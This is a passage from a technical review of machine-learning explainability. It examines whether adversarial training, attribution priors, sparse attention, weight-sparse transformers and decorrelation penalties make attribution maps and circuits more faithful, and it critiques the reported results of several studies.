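| Fashion-MNIST, gradients | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.22 → 0.21 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 |
| Fashion-MNIST, integrated gradients | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.32 → 0.31 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
| CIFAR-10, gradients | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 |
| CIFAR-10, integrated gradients | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.42 → 0.49 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
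| ImageNette, gradients | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.13 → 0.13 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 |
| ImageNette, integrated gradients | 0.63 → 0.66 | 0.33 → 0.40 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made the maps sparser in every row, but the results show no sign that larger gains in sparsity bring larger gains in faithfulness. The largest gain in sparsity, for gradients on Fashion-MNIST, came with a slightly lower ROAD score. One of the two largest gains in faithfulness, for integrated gradients on ImageNette, came with almost no change in sparsity. Six comparisons are too few to rule out a connection, however.

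The maps also became more stable under image noise that left the prediction unchanged, and the filter improved this further. But stability relative to the network's output, measured by ROS, got worse. ROS is the worst-case ratio of the relative change in the map to the change in the network's class scores when an image is slightly altered.

Part of this deterioration may come from the formula, which divides the change in the map by the change in class scores. If an ordinary network's map changes by 50% and its scores by 2, the result is 0.25. If an adversarially trained network's map changes by only 20% and its scores by 0.5, the result is 0.4, which counts as less stable although the map changed less. The formula also uses the relative change of each entry, so a pixel whose attribution moves from 0.001 to 0.011 has changed by 1,000%, while one that moves from 1 to 1.01 has changed by 1%.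 This puts sparse maps at a disadvantage because they have many near-zero entries.

The filter recovers only part of the lost output-side stability, and for gradients on CIFAR-10 almost none of it. In every row, the filtered network still scores worse than the ordinary one. (For CIFAR-10 with integrated gradients, the paper elsewhere gives 4.16 instead of 4.36, which would beat ordinary training.)

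Adversarial training sharply reduced accuracy on unaltered images, from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, where the filter lowered it further to 66.6%. Much of this loss may be avoidable. On CIFAR-10, Chalasani and colleagues had gained 0.08 in Gini for integrated gradients and lost about half a percentage point of accuracy, while this study gained 0.10 and lost ten points. Adversarial training also doesn't always produce cleaner maps. In the traffic-sign study by Suwal and colleagues, it made them noisier.

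The researchers also showed gradient maps to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students rated, on a five-point scale, whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision. Average ratings were 2.08 for ordinary training, 2.99 for adversarial training and 3.33 with the filter. In a direct comparison, 58% found the filtered network's map the most comprehensible, 27% chose adversarial training and 15% chose ordinary training. Some participants described the adversarial maps as sharper but incomplete.

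The trust ratings should worry anyone who relies on such maps. When asked whether the map made them trust the classification, participants gave the ordinary network 2.02 and the other two 3.08 and 3.14. Yet the ordinary network was about ten points more accurate on unaltered images from these datasets.

### Training on the attributions themselves

Adversarial training affects the map indirectly. A more direct method is to compute attributions during training and add a penalty on them to the loss, which Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019) call an attribution prior in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*. Chalasani and colleagues prove that, for one-layer models, penalising the integrated gradients of the loss between an input and its worst neighbour within the budget gives exactly the adversarial loss.

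Erion and colleagues use expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over baselines drawn from the training data. For each feature i, they average the absolute attribution over all examples to get $\bar\phi_i$, and then reward inequality between features:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - 2\lambda\,G(\bar\phi)$$

where G is the Gini coefficient. Averaging first means that the penalty asks for few features overall, not for a sparse map of each example. If four patients each depended on a different one of four features, every individual map would be as sparse as possible, but the average would be uniform and G would be zero.

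They tested this on health records from 13,000 people, predicting who would survive ten years from 118 inputs. Each of 200 repetitions used a new random sample of 100 people for training and 100 for choosing the penalty strength. The attribution prior gave significantly better predictions and sparser attributions than the established alternatives. Its reported test statistics allow a rough estimate of how often it won, if the differences between paired runs follow a bell curve:

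| Alternative penalty | Attribution prior more accurate | Attribution prior sparser |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 62% of runs | 87% |
| L1 on expected gradients | 79% | 99% |
| Gini on plain gradients | 86% | 81% |
| L1 on plain gradients | 90% | over 99% |
| None | 94% | over 99% |

Accuracy was consistently but modestly higher than with an ordinary L1 weight penalty. Moving the L1 penalty from the weights to the attributions didn't help, so the Gini form seems to matter as well as applying the penalty to attributions. Erion and colleagues point out that an L1 penalty can be lower for a less sparse solution. For example, it is lower for a weight of 0.05 on each of ten features than for a weight of 1 on a single feature.

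With 118 inputs and 100 training examples, a restriction that reduces overfitting can improve predictions even if it doesn't improve explanations. The sparsity result is also partly circular, because Erion and colleagues measured sparsity with the same Gini coefficient that they had trained the networks to increase through the prior.

They also used their framework to produce smoother maps for photographs by penalising differences in attribution between neighbouring pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 93% to 85%, or to 92.5% with a weaker penalty. A third prior made attributions more similar across related genes. Since training can make maps smooth, sparse or grouped, a map's shape is weak evidence about which inputs the network relies on.

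### A tidy map can hide a dependence

A network can sometimes satisfy an attribution penalty without changing its decisions. Erion and colleagues noticed that it could lower the smoothness penalty by scaling all attributions towards zero. They prevented this by normalising each map before computing the penalty, but other workarounds are harder to prevent.

Return to the seabirds that always appear over water. Let $x_1$ be the evidence for the bird and $x_2$ the evidence for water, both 1 in seabird photographs and both 0 in the others. Consider three functions that give the correct score on all training images:

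| Function | Integrated gradients for bird and water | Score after removing the water |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| $x_1 - (x_1 - x_2)^2$ | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The second function produces a map that highlights only the bird, yet its score drops to zero without the water. Bird and water always increase together along the path that integrated gradients uses, so the squared term stays flat and the water gets no credit. Expected gradients also gives the water no credit, because its baselines are other training images. The plain gradient at the photograph gives it none either.

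A sparsity penalty on these maps is therefore the same for the first two functions and higher for the third. But the third function, whose map marks the water, depends on the water less than the second does. Nothing about ordinary training particularly favors the second function, so the example shows only that a penalty allows such a function, not that it usually produces one.

Adversarial training is somewhat harder to fool because it tests how the network responds to altered images. A perturbation of size 0.1 can lower the first function's score by 0.1 and the second's by 0.14, so training slightly favours the first. But removing the water changes $x_2$ by 1, ten times the size of the perturbations used in training. Photographs with the water replaced would clearly distinguish the two functions.

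## Sparse attention, sparse weights and decorrelated features in language models

Many networks that process text contain attention weights, which give each word a share of the influence on a later step and so resemble an attribution map. In the main test on text, forcing most of these weights to zero did not help show which few words mattered, although researchers had hoped it would. More recent work has made the weights and attention links of language models sparse. This has brought clearer gains in explaining the models' internal parts, but not in identifying which input words matter.

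### From attention weights to a map of the words

A text classifier with attention turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector, and an encoder then computes a representation $h_i$ for each position. The attention mechanism gives every position a score $z_i$. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1, and the network makes its prediction from the weighted average

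$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i h_i$$

If "dreadful" has a weight of 0.6 in a film review, it is tempting to conclude that this word decided the prediction. But softmax never outputs exactly zero, so every word keeps some weight. Sparsemax fixes this by choosing the valid set of weights closest to the scores:

$$\alpha = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - z\rVert^2 \quad\text{with } p_i \ge 0,\ \sum_i p_i = 1$$

For scores of 1.2, 0.9 and 0.1, softmax gives weights of 0.48, 0.36 and 0.16, while sparsemax gives 0.65, 0.35 and 0. A variant called sparsegen controls the degree of sparsity with a setting λ. Its simplest form divides all scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax. With λ = 0.5 the weights become 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and with λ = 0.8 the first word gets all the weight. These functions aren't strictly penalties, because they add nothing to the loss, but they serve the same purpose.

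However, the weights apply to the encoder's representations, not to the words. In the phrase "not good", the representation at "good" can contain the negation. The network can then put all its attention weight on "good" and none on "not", although deleting "not" would reverse the prediction. CAM has the same weakness on molecules.

### Sparse attention did not single out a few words

In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested how much this mixing matters. They trained two small networks, a bidirectional LSTM (which processes a text word by word in both directions) and a two-layer transformer, on three binary classification tasks: film reviews from IMDb, single sentences from the sentiment dataset SST, and newsgroup posts from 20News. The baseline networks reached 79% to 91% accuracy.

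To measure how widely influence spreads, they computed the gradient of each representation's size with respect to every word and rescaled these gradients into shares $p_i$ that add up to 1. They then took the normalised entropy over the n words:

$$\tilde H = -\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The score is 0 if one word has all the influence and 1 if all words have the same influence. On IMDb, both networks scored 0.72 with sparsemax, which is what a 200-word review would score if about 45 words had equal influence and the rest had none. Sparse attention weights over representations influenced by so many words can't identify a small set of words.

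In five of the six comparisons Meister and colleagues report, the entropy was slightly lower with sparsemax than with softmax. This doesn't support their suggestion that sparse attention may even encourage the encoder to mix words more, though that would make sense, since a network that can use only a few positions would benefit from gathering information there.

They also confirmed that information can move between positions. In one experiment, they forced an LSTM's attention on IMDb to differ as much as possible from its original pattern. Accuracy fell from 90% to 76% when the rest of the network stayed fixed, but was 90% when they trained a new network to meet the same goal. The new network had learned to put the information at the positions it attended to.

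The mixing would matter less if sparse attention still made the final prediction depend on fewer words. Meister and colleagues tested this by computing the entropy of each word's influence on the prediction, which stayed high at every level of sparsity. They state that the entropy rose as attention became sparser, but the correlations they report between λ and entropy are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Since a larger λ means sparser attention, negative correlations imply that the entropy fell. Either the signs or the interpretation must be wrong, so only the high level of the entropy is solid evidence.

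Finally, they compared the attention weights with gradient-based importance, using Kendall's tau:

| Network and dataset | Agreement for words, softmax → sparsemax | Agreement for representations, softmax → sparsemax |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 → 0.31 | 0.77 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20News | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.78 → 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 → 0.45 | 0.80 → 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 → 0.44 | 0.76 → 0.92 |
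| Transformer, 20News | 0.54 → 0.47 | 0.62 → 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.89 → 0.88 |

The near-perfect agreement for the LSTM's representations is largely automatic, because a representation with zero weight drops out of the average and so has zero gradient too. For words, agreement fell in four cases and rose in two. On IMDb, it also declined steadily as λ increased, which Meister and colleagues take as a sign that sparsity may make attention less faithful.

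Part of that decline may come from the measure. Sparse attention gives many words the same weight of zero, and the version of Kendall's tau in the study can't reach 1 when only one of the two rankings has ties. Suppose 50 words of a 200-word review have nonzero weights and the importance scores have no ties. If the attention weights rank those 50 words in the same order as the importance scores, and every other word is less important, tau is 0.66. With 10 nonzero weights, the maximum is 0.31. Sparse attribution maps have a similar problem with AUROC.

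This attribution study is good evidence that sparse attention doesn't reveal a small set of influential words, but weak evidence that it makes explanations worse.

Treviso and Martins (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion in *The Explanation Game*. They treat an explanation as a message in which an explainer passes on a few words from the text, and a listener, either a person or a simple model, guesses what the classifier predicted. Sparse attention made this kind of explanation more useful. But the listener can guess correctly without learning what the classifier relied on. Anyone who receives the word "excellent" will guess that the classifier predicted a positive review, even if the classifier used other words. Communication success can therefore improve without any gain in faithfulness, and vice versa.

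### When the relevant segment is known

In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built an image task in which the evidence for each label is known. Each example is a mosaic of nine CIFAR-10 pictures. One tile shows a car, a plane or a bird and determines the label, while the other eight come from the remaining seven classes. One part of the network scores each tile separately, and the attention function turns the scores into weights. Another part classifies the weighted average of the tiles.

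They measured how often the correct tile got the highest score. This is in effect a pointing game, and random scores would succeed 11% of the time. These are averages over three training runs, with the network averaging the tiles' pixels directly:

| Attention function | Accuracy | Correct tile ranked first | Tiles with weight above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% | 4.2 |
| Softmax with entropy penalty | 94.8% | 80.0% | 3.5 |
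| Sparsemax | 95.8% | 91.4% | 1.9 |
| Spherical softmax | 95.2% | 91.1% | 2.6 |
| Hard attention (a single tile) | 92.1% | 87.6% | 1.3 |

Sparsemax improved the ranking by almost 12 percentage points without reducing accuracy. The entropy penalty, which adds the entropy of the attention weights to the loss, made the weights sparser but left the ranking unchanged. One likely reason is that a network can lower the entropy by giving more weight to whichever tile already has the most. If the wrong tile has a weight of 0.5 and the correct one 0.4, moving weight to the wrong tile lowers the penalty.

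Sparsity doesn't fully explain the gain from sparsemax either. When the network averaged the features of its sixth layer instead of pixels, sparsemax still made the weights sparser than softmax, but ranked the correct tile first slightly less often (85.5% against 86.2%). Spherical softmax, which makes each weight proportional to the squared score, reached 91.3% with the same features, although its weights were no sparser than softmax's. On a synthetic dataset of two-dimensional points, sparsemax gave no improvement over softmax (77.1% against 77.8%).

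An accurate network can also systematically rank the wrong segment first. In one of Pandey and colleagues' three-class examples, the network gave high scores to the relevant segments of two classes but treated those of the third as background. It could still identify the third class by elimination, because neither of the other two was present. Accuracy was 100%, but the correct segment ranked first for only about 67% of the inputs. In the rest, a sparser map would have put more weight on a background segment.

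### Why the results differ

The mosaic network scores and processes each tile separately, so a tile's representation contains no information from other tiles, and a tile with zero weight contributes nothing to the average. In the text classifiers, the encoder mixes information across words before attention is applied, so a word with zero attention weight can still influence the prediction through its neighbours. Sparse attention weights are therefore much more informative about the input in the mosaic network than in the text classifiers.

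The tasks also differ in how much evidence each input contains. A mosaic's label depends on one tile by construction, while a film review may contain dozens of words that express an opinion. High entropy on IMDb may arise partly because the network correctly uses many words. A penalty that forced it to rely on only three could make the map clearer but the classifier worse.

The two studies also measured different things. Pandey and colleagues compared attention with the known evidence, which is a test of localisation. Meister and colleagues compared it with gradients and the effects of removing words, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. To tell these explanations apart, one could add an encoder that mixes the mosaic's tiles before attention. If the gain from sparsemax disappeared, mixing would be the likely cause.

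### Weight-sparse transformers and their circuits

Much recent research on language models explains a behaviour by finding its circuit, a small set of internal components that is sufficient for the behaviour. A transformer language model keeps a vector, called the residual stream, at every token. Attention heads copy information between tokens, and neurons process the information at each token. Both read from the residual stream and add their outputs to it. A circuit consists of the neurons, heads and channels that matter for the behaviour and the connections between them.

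In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which almost all of these connections are missing. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They tightened this limit over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network. They found that some activation sparsity helped on top of weight sparsity, but too much hurt.

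The models learned to write Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the correct quotation mark to close a string, the researchers searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when every component outside it was frozen at its average activation. At a comparable language-modelling loss, circuits in the sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model. Removing the circuit while leaving the rest intact severely damaged performance, so the components were necessary as well as sufficient.

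The circuit for closing strings contains 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another has a positive value for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. An attention head then copies this value to the end of the string.

Another circuit helped the researchers predict a failure. To decide how many brackets should close a list, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than a short list with one bracket would produce. The model should therefore make mistakes on long nested lists, and it did, even with the full network active. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Correctly predicting behaviour on new inputs is stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size.

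The bracket circuit also shows why a gain in circuits doesn't establish a gain in attribution maps. It has few components, but it averages over every token in the context, so a faithful map of its prediction may well spread over the whole text. Gao and colleagues measured circuits and did not compare attribution maps.

Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model improves both, but sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. The researchers have not yet kept the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider it unlikely that such models will ever match the most capable ones. In a post about *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes the advantage of sparse weights as certainty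 that the interactions are sparse, with no small leftover weights interfering.

To get around this limitation, the researchers also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. They describe this result as preliminary.

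### A small circuit can misrepresent the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work on short English stories and largely confirmed the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and on the third only some did. But Drori found that the search for a small circuit can produce one that the full model doesn't use.

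In the clearest demonstration, Drori changed a task in which the model completes a sentence with "he" or "she". The circuit now had to produce "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, an arbitrary rule that the model had no reason to learn. The search still found a circuit with more than 95% accuracy, using about 30 nodes compared with about 10 for the real task. The search can therefore assemble a mechanism from parts that served other purposes in the model.

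Another experiment tested whether circuits behave like the full model on new prompts. In sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged...", the model should continue with the pronoun for the first person named, here "him". Drori searched for circuits using only pairs of names of opposite gender. A circuit could then succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The full model also gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender, so it couldn't have been relying on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 successful searches found circuits that gave the correct pronoun almost no probability in that case.

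The network's normalisation step makes such circuits easier to find. Suppose 50 components each contribute 0.1 to the correct answer, and a circuit keeps only 5 of them. The total contribution falls from 5 to 0.5, but if the whole vector also shrinks tenfold, normalisation scales it back up and the answer looks as strong as before. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger.

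These results don't refute Gao and colleagues, whose circuits also passed tests on unusual inputs. Drori set the excluded components to zero, while Gao and colleagues used their average values, which may give more faithful circuits but with many more nodes. The criticism applies to the search method, not to training with sparse weights. But it means that making circuits 16 times smaller doesn't by itself improve understanding 16-fold.

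### Describing one weight at a time

A newer test examines single weights instead of searching for circuits. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a short rule can predict when a single weight matters. They set the weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed most, and had another language model propose up to 100 rules as short Python functions. One such rule is that the weight matters at the words "import" and "from".

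To score a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applies, and then only where it doesn't. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it where the rule applies reduces that increase to 0.0001. The rule has then recovered 90% of the effect. If restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply leaves an increase of 0.0008, 20% of the effect lies outside the rule. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8, and a weight needs a score of at least 0.75 to count as interpretable. A rule may apply to no more than half of all positions, because otherwise a rule that applies everywhere would pass.

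These are the shares of nonzero weights that passed, with the strictest test requiring reliable scores over ten new samples of text:

| Model | Same text used to write the rule | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

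The best comparison is between Drori's two models, which have the same architecture and training data. Sparse training raised the share from 1.5% to 9.6%. The gap between the models of Gao and colleagues and Pythia-70m is larger, but those models also differ in training data and design. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed the strict test.

Part of the advantage may come from the size of each weight's effect. A sparse model uses fewer weights to do the same work, so removing one has a larger effect, and larger effects are easier to describe reliably. The sparse models did have more high-impact weights, but the advantage reportedly remained when comparing weights of similar impact.

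The study evaluated only descriptions of components, and those descriptions covered when a weight matters, not what it computes. It also doesn't establish how much sparsity reduces performance, because it compares language-modelling losses only between the two sparse models, not with either dense model.

### Sparse attention added after training

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took existing models and made only their attention sparse. They gave every pair of tokens in each attention head a gate that is either open or closed. A closed gate blocks all information between the two tokens. Unlike sparsemax, whose weights always add up to 1, these gates allow a head to pass on nothing.

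Training minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the language-modelling loss within a limit τ:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_{\text{task}} \le \tau$$

where $|A_l|$ is the number of open gates in layer l. The pressure towards sparsity rises automatically when the loss is below the limit and eases when it is above. This makes the trade-off explicit, whereas Henderson and colleagues had to choose the strength of their penalties by judgement.

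The researchers allowed the loss to rise from 3.48 to 3.50 for GPT-2, a small older model, and from 2.25 to 2.29 for the seven-billion-parameter OLMo. These increases raise perplexity, a standard measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by about 2% and 4%. OLMo also largely kept its scores on a range of benchmarks. The drop in performance is small, but the claim that there is none is slightly too strong.

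In return, only 0.22% of GPT-2's attention links and 0.44% of OLMo's remained active. In a 64-token text, the length used with GPT-2, this leaves fewer than ten links per head on average.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues ranked components by how much each one affected the model's preference for a correct answer over a wrong one. They then counted how many it took to account for 90% of that preference. Across the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. For example, GPT-2's circuit for copying a sequence of letters had 61 heads before the procedure and 9 after it.

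The reduction in links is partly automatic. GPT-2 has 144 heads, and each can connect 2,080 pairs of tokens in a 64-token text, so there are about 300,000 possible links. If 0.22% of them are active, no circuit can contain more than about 660. Since training doesn't directly limit the number of heads, the smaller reduction in heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler.

The study also examined attribution graphs, which show how internal features influence one another and the output. For GPT-2, explaining 90% of the effect between two features took 16.1 times fewer token pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than in the original model. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried most of the effect from the features for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Draye and colleagues didn't test whether attribution maps, which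 score the input words rather than internal features, improved.

Their circuits describe the retrained sparse model. The original model may solve the same tasks differently, even though the researchers also trained the sparse model to match its predictions. They ran the circuit search both with the excluded components' activations set to zero and with them set to their averages, and reported whichever circuit was smaller. Drori's results are a reason to check such circuits on prompts that distinguish between possible rules.

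### Decorrelation and neurons with a single meaning

Researchers have applied decorrelation to language models for a related purpose. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which makes them hard to describe. One explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. A neuron that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic.

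In *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024) tried to encourage such neurons with a method called DecPO. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one people prefer. DecPO adds the standard decorrelation penalty with a weight of 0.0001. This penalty is the squared distance between $zz^\top$ and the identity matrix, where $z$ contains normalised activations. The researchers measured success by how much activations differ between texts, calculated as one minus their cosine similarity.

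This measure is indirect and doesn't show whether each neuron has a single meaning. If two texts produce the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in a pair of neurons, each neuron responds to only one text. Rotating these activations by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), so both neurons respond to both texts. The penalty is zero in both cases because the two activation vectors are orthogonal before and after the rotation.

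Yan and colleagues justify the measure with a linear model. They argue that if the weight matrix satisfies $W^\top W = D$ for a diagonal matrix $D$, and the inputs satisfy $X^\top X = I$, then the activations $Z = WX$ satisfy $Z^\top Z = D$. But $Z^\top Z$ equals $X^\top D X$, which need not be diagonal. If $D$ has the diagonal entries 1 and 4 and $X$ is a rotation by 45 degrees, the off-diagonal entries are 1.5. The argument works when all the diagonal entries of $D$ are equal, but not in general.

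The training results also have more than one possible explanation. In a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, ordinary DPO already made the activations much less similar, but this effect weakened as the model overfitted. DecPO mainly slowed that weakening. Its penalty may therefore have worked partly by reducing overfitting in general, as DeCov does. The researchers report higher variance across neurons as a sign of sparser activations, but this variance also rises if all activations grow.

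They report better preference alignment, with no sign of a trade-off. Their interpretability evidence is about neurons. Besides these indirect measures, they examined which words are associated with the most prominent neurons. DecPO's results are not evidence about attribution maps or circuits.

SAFR, which Chang, Deng and Chen introduced in 2025, encourages a network to use separate neurons for important words but allows related words to share neurons. A learned mask picks out the important words, and attention weights identify the related pairs. The researchers report better interpretability on two text classification tasks without a loss of accuracy. They explain the network by showing how its inner neurons are allocated to words.

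Full decorrelation penalises the similarity between "good" and "great" as much as any other, a problem SAFR avoids by allowing related words to share neurons. But SAFR relies on an importance score before it produces an explanation. If the mask marks the wrong words, the penalty gives those words separate neurons. The network may then come to rely on them, or it may only represent them more neatly, and a reader can't tell which from a picture of the neurons. A more direct test would be to replace the marked words and compare how much the predictions change in networks trained with and without the penalty.

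### Orthogonal features in a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders look for single-meaning features without requiring each one to be a neuron. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation vector x of the language model as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i$$

Each $v_i$ is the direction of one feature, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active. There are usually many more features than dimensions in $x$, but the autoencoder is trained to reconstruct $x$ closely using only a few at a time. Researchers then interpret each feature from the texts that activate it. This method makes the description of $x$ sparse without changing the language model. The part of $x$ that the autoencoder can't reconstruct remains unexplained.

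An extra network, such as a sparse autoencoder, may not always be necessary. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that language models' ordinary neurons are as sparse a set of features as those from sparse autoencoders, and they use these neurons to trace circuits. If this holds widely, the difference between sparse and dense models in circuit studies may depend partly on how researchers search the dense ones.

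Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Identifying Intervenable and Interpretable Features via Orthogonality Regularization*, combine a sparse autoencoder with a decorrelation penalty. They fine-tune a language model around a fixed autoencoder and push its feature directions towards orthogonality so that they can change one feature without changing others. If two unit-length directions have a cosine of 0.5, adding 4 units along the first also adds 2 along the second, compared with 0.2 at a cosine of 0.05.

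Features can't all be orthogonal when there are more features than dimensions. With 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, the typical cosine between two features can't fall below 0.035, and random directions average about 0.036. A penalty can therefore do little to reduce the average overlap, though it can separate particular features that overlap strongly.

Miller and colleagues report that performance on the target data stayed essentially unchanged and that interventions on single features became more isolated. The written descriptions of the features also became less similar to one another as the penalty grew. Less similar descriptions are easier to tell apart but not necessarily more accurate. The more isolated interventions are better evidence that the features are useful, but neither result shows which words of the input a prediction relied on.

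## Whether a better-placed map is a more faithful one

Most of the improvements in maps so far are in localisation, meaning that the map falls more squarely on the ring, animal or tile that determines the label. Akter and colleagues measured both localisation and faithfulness on the same networks to see whether better-localised maps are also more faithful.

### Brain scans with better placement and unclear faithfulness

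Akter and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to distinguish three kinds of brain tumour: meningioma, glioma and pituitary tumours. The dataset contains 3,064 MRI slices from 233 patients, on which radiologists had outlined the tumour. They split the patients into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no patient appeared in both the training and the test data.

Some of the networks trained with an extra penalty called contrastive Grad-CAM consistency (CGC). It crops or flips each image and compares two maps. One, $a_i$, is the original image's Grad-CAM map after the same crop or flip. The other, $b_i$, is the map of the altered image. For a batch of n images, the penalty on image i is

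$$L_i = -\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,b_j)/\tau)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ is 0.5. The penalty is low when an image's two maps resemble each other more than they resemble the maps of other images. Training never uses the tumour outlines.

CGC is neither a sparsity penalty nor a decorrelation penalty, since it doesn't limit the number of active features or the correlation between them. (It may still favour compact maps. Grad-CAM maps have no negative values, so the maps of two images have zero similarity only if they don't overlap.) The lesson still applies because the inference is the same for every penalty: the map has moved onto the evidence, so the explanation must be better. These are the results, with standard deviations across the five groups:

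| Measure | Ordinary training | With CGC |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.63 ± 1.91% | 94.87 ± 1.56% |
| Pointing game | 27.24 ± 3.76% | 36.02 ± 4.00% |
| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17 ± 1.60% | 18.01 ± 2.70% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.78 ± 0.07 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 ± 0.07 | 0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Region removal (higher is better) | 0.57 ± 0.04 | 0.57 ± 0.07 |

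Localisation improved, although the map's highest point still missed the tumour in 64% of scans. Of the three faithfulness scores, insertion improved and deletion got worse. The third, region removal, which divides the scan into 70 patches and removes them in order of importance, didn't change. Akter and colleagues conclude that better localisation is not evidence of better faithfulness overall.

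That conclusion is sound, but the results don't show that faithfulness stayed the same either. The insertion and deletion scores both rose by 0.05, so the gap between them is 0.37 with and without the penalty. Both scores would rise like this if the penalised network gave the correct class a higher probability on damaged scans, whatever order the pixels were inserted or deleted in.

The ordinary network's scores for each tumour type also suggest that the curves depend heavily on how the network handles damaged scans. Insertion was 0.96 for meningioma, 0.81 for glioma and 0.43 for pituitary tumours, while deletion was 0.69, 0.39 and 0.07 in the same order. The meningioma maps look best on insertion and worst on deletion, probably because the network tends to predict meningioma when most of the scan is missing.

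All the networks used a single random seed, so the standard deviations reflect differences between patients, not between training runs. Akter and colleagues also cite earlier work that predicted the tumour type in this dataset from information outside the tumour, such as the anatomy visible in the chosen slice. The ordinary network classified 94.87% of pituitary tumours correctly, but its map peaked inside the tumour in only 7.13% of those scans. If the network recognises these slices by their anatomy, the maps that peak outside the tumour are faithful, and moving them onto the tumour would make them less faithful unless the network also started to use the tumour.

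### When a network solves the task another way

Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer (2021), in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, raised this objection for graph networks, where researchers often plant the evidence themselves. A network may solve the task without the planted evidence, in which case a faithful map scores badly. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) summarises their examples. A network may need only part of the planted shape, or it may learn to recognise one class and assign everything else to the other. *DT+GNN* (2022) describes a network that did the latter when it had to tell graphs containing a "house" (a square with a triangular roof) from graphs containing a ring. It learned to recognise only the house. No part of a ring graph is evidence for "not a house", so a map that leaves the ring blank is correct.

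Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found an unintended rule in three of four benchmarks. In one of them, BA2Motif, each graph has a random part with either a house or a five-node ring attached. The house has one more link than the ring, which raises the total in a 25-node graph from 25 links to 26 and the average per node from 2 to 2.08. A network can therefore classify every graph by counting links, without recognising either shape.

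They trained several architectures, all of which reached 100% accuracy. Then they scored each CAM map twice, once against the planted shape and once against the nodes with more than three links, which are the evidence under the counting rule. These are the AUROC scores for two of the architectures:

| Dataset | Recursive network: shape → counting | Convolutional network: shape → counting |
|---|---|---|
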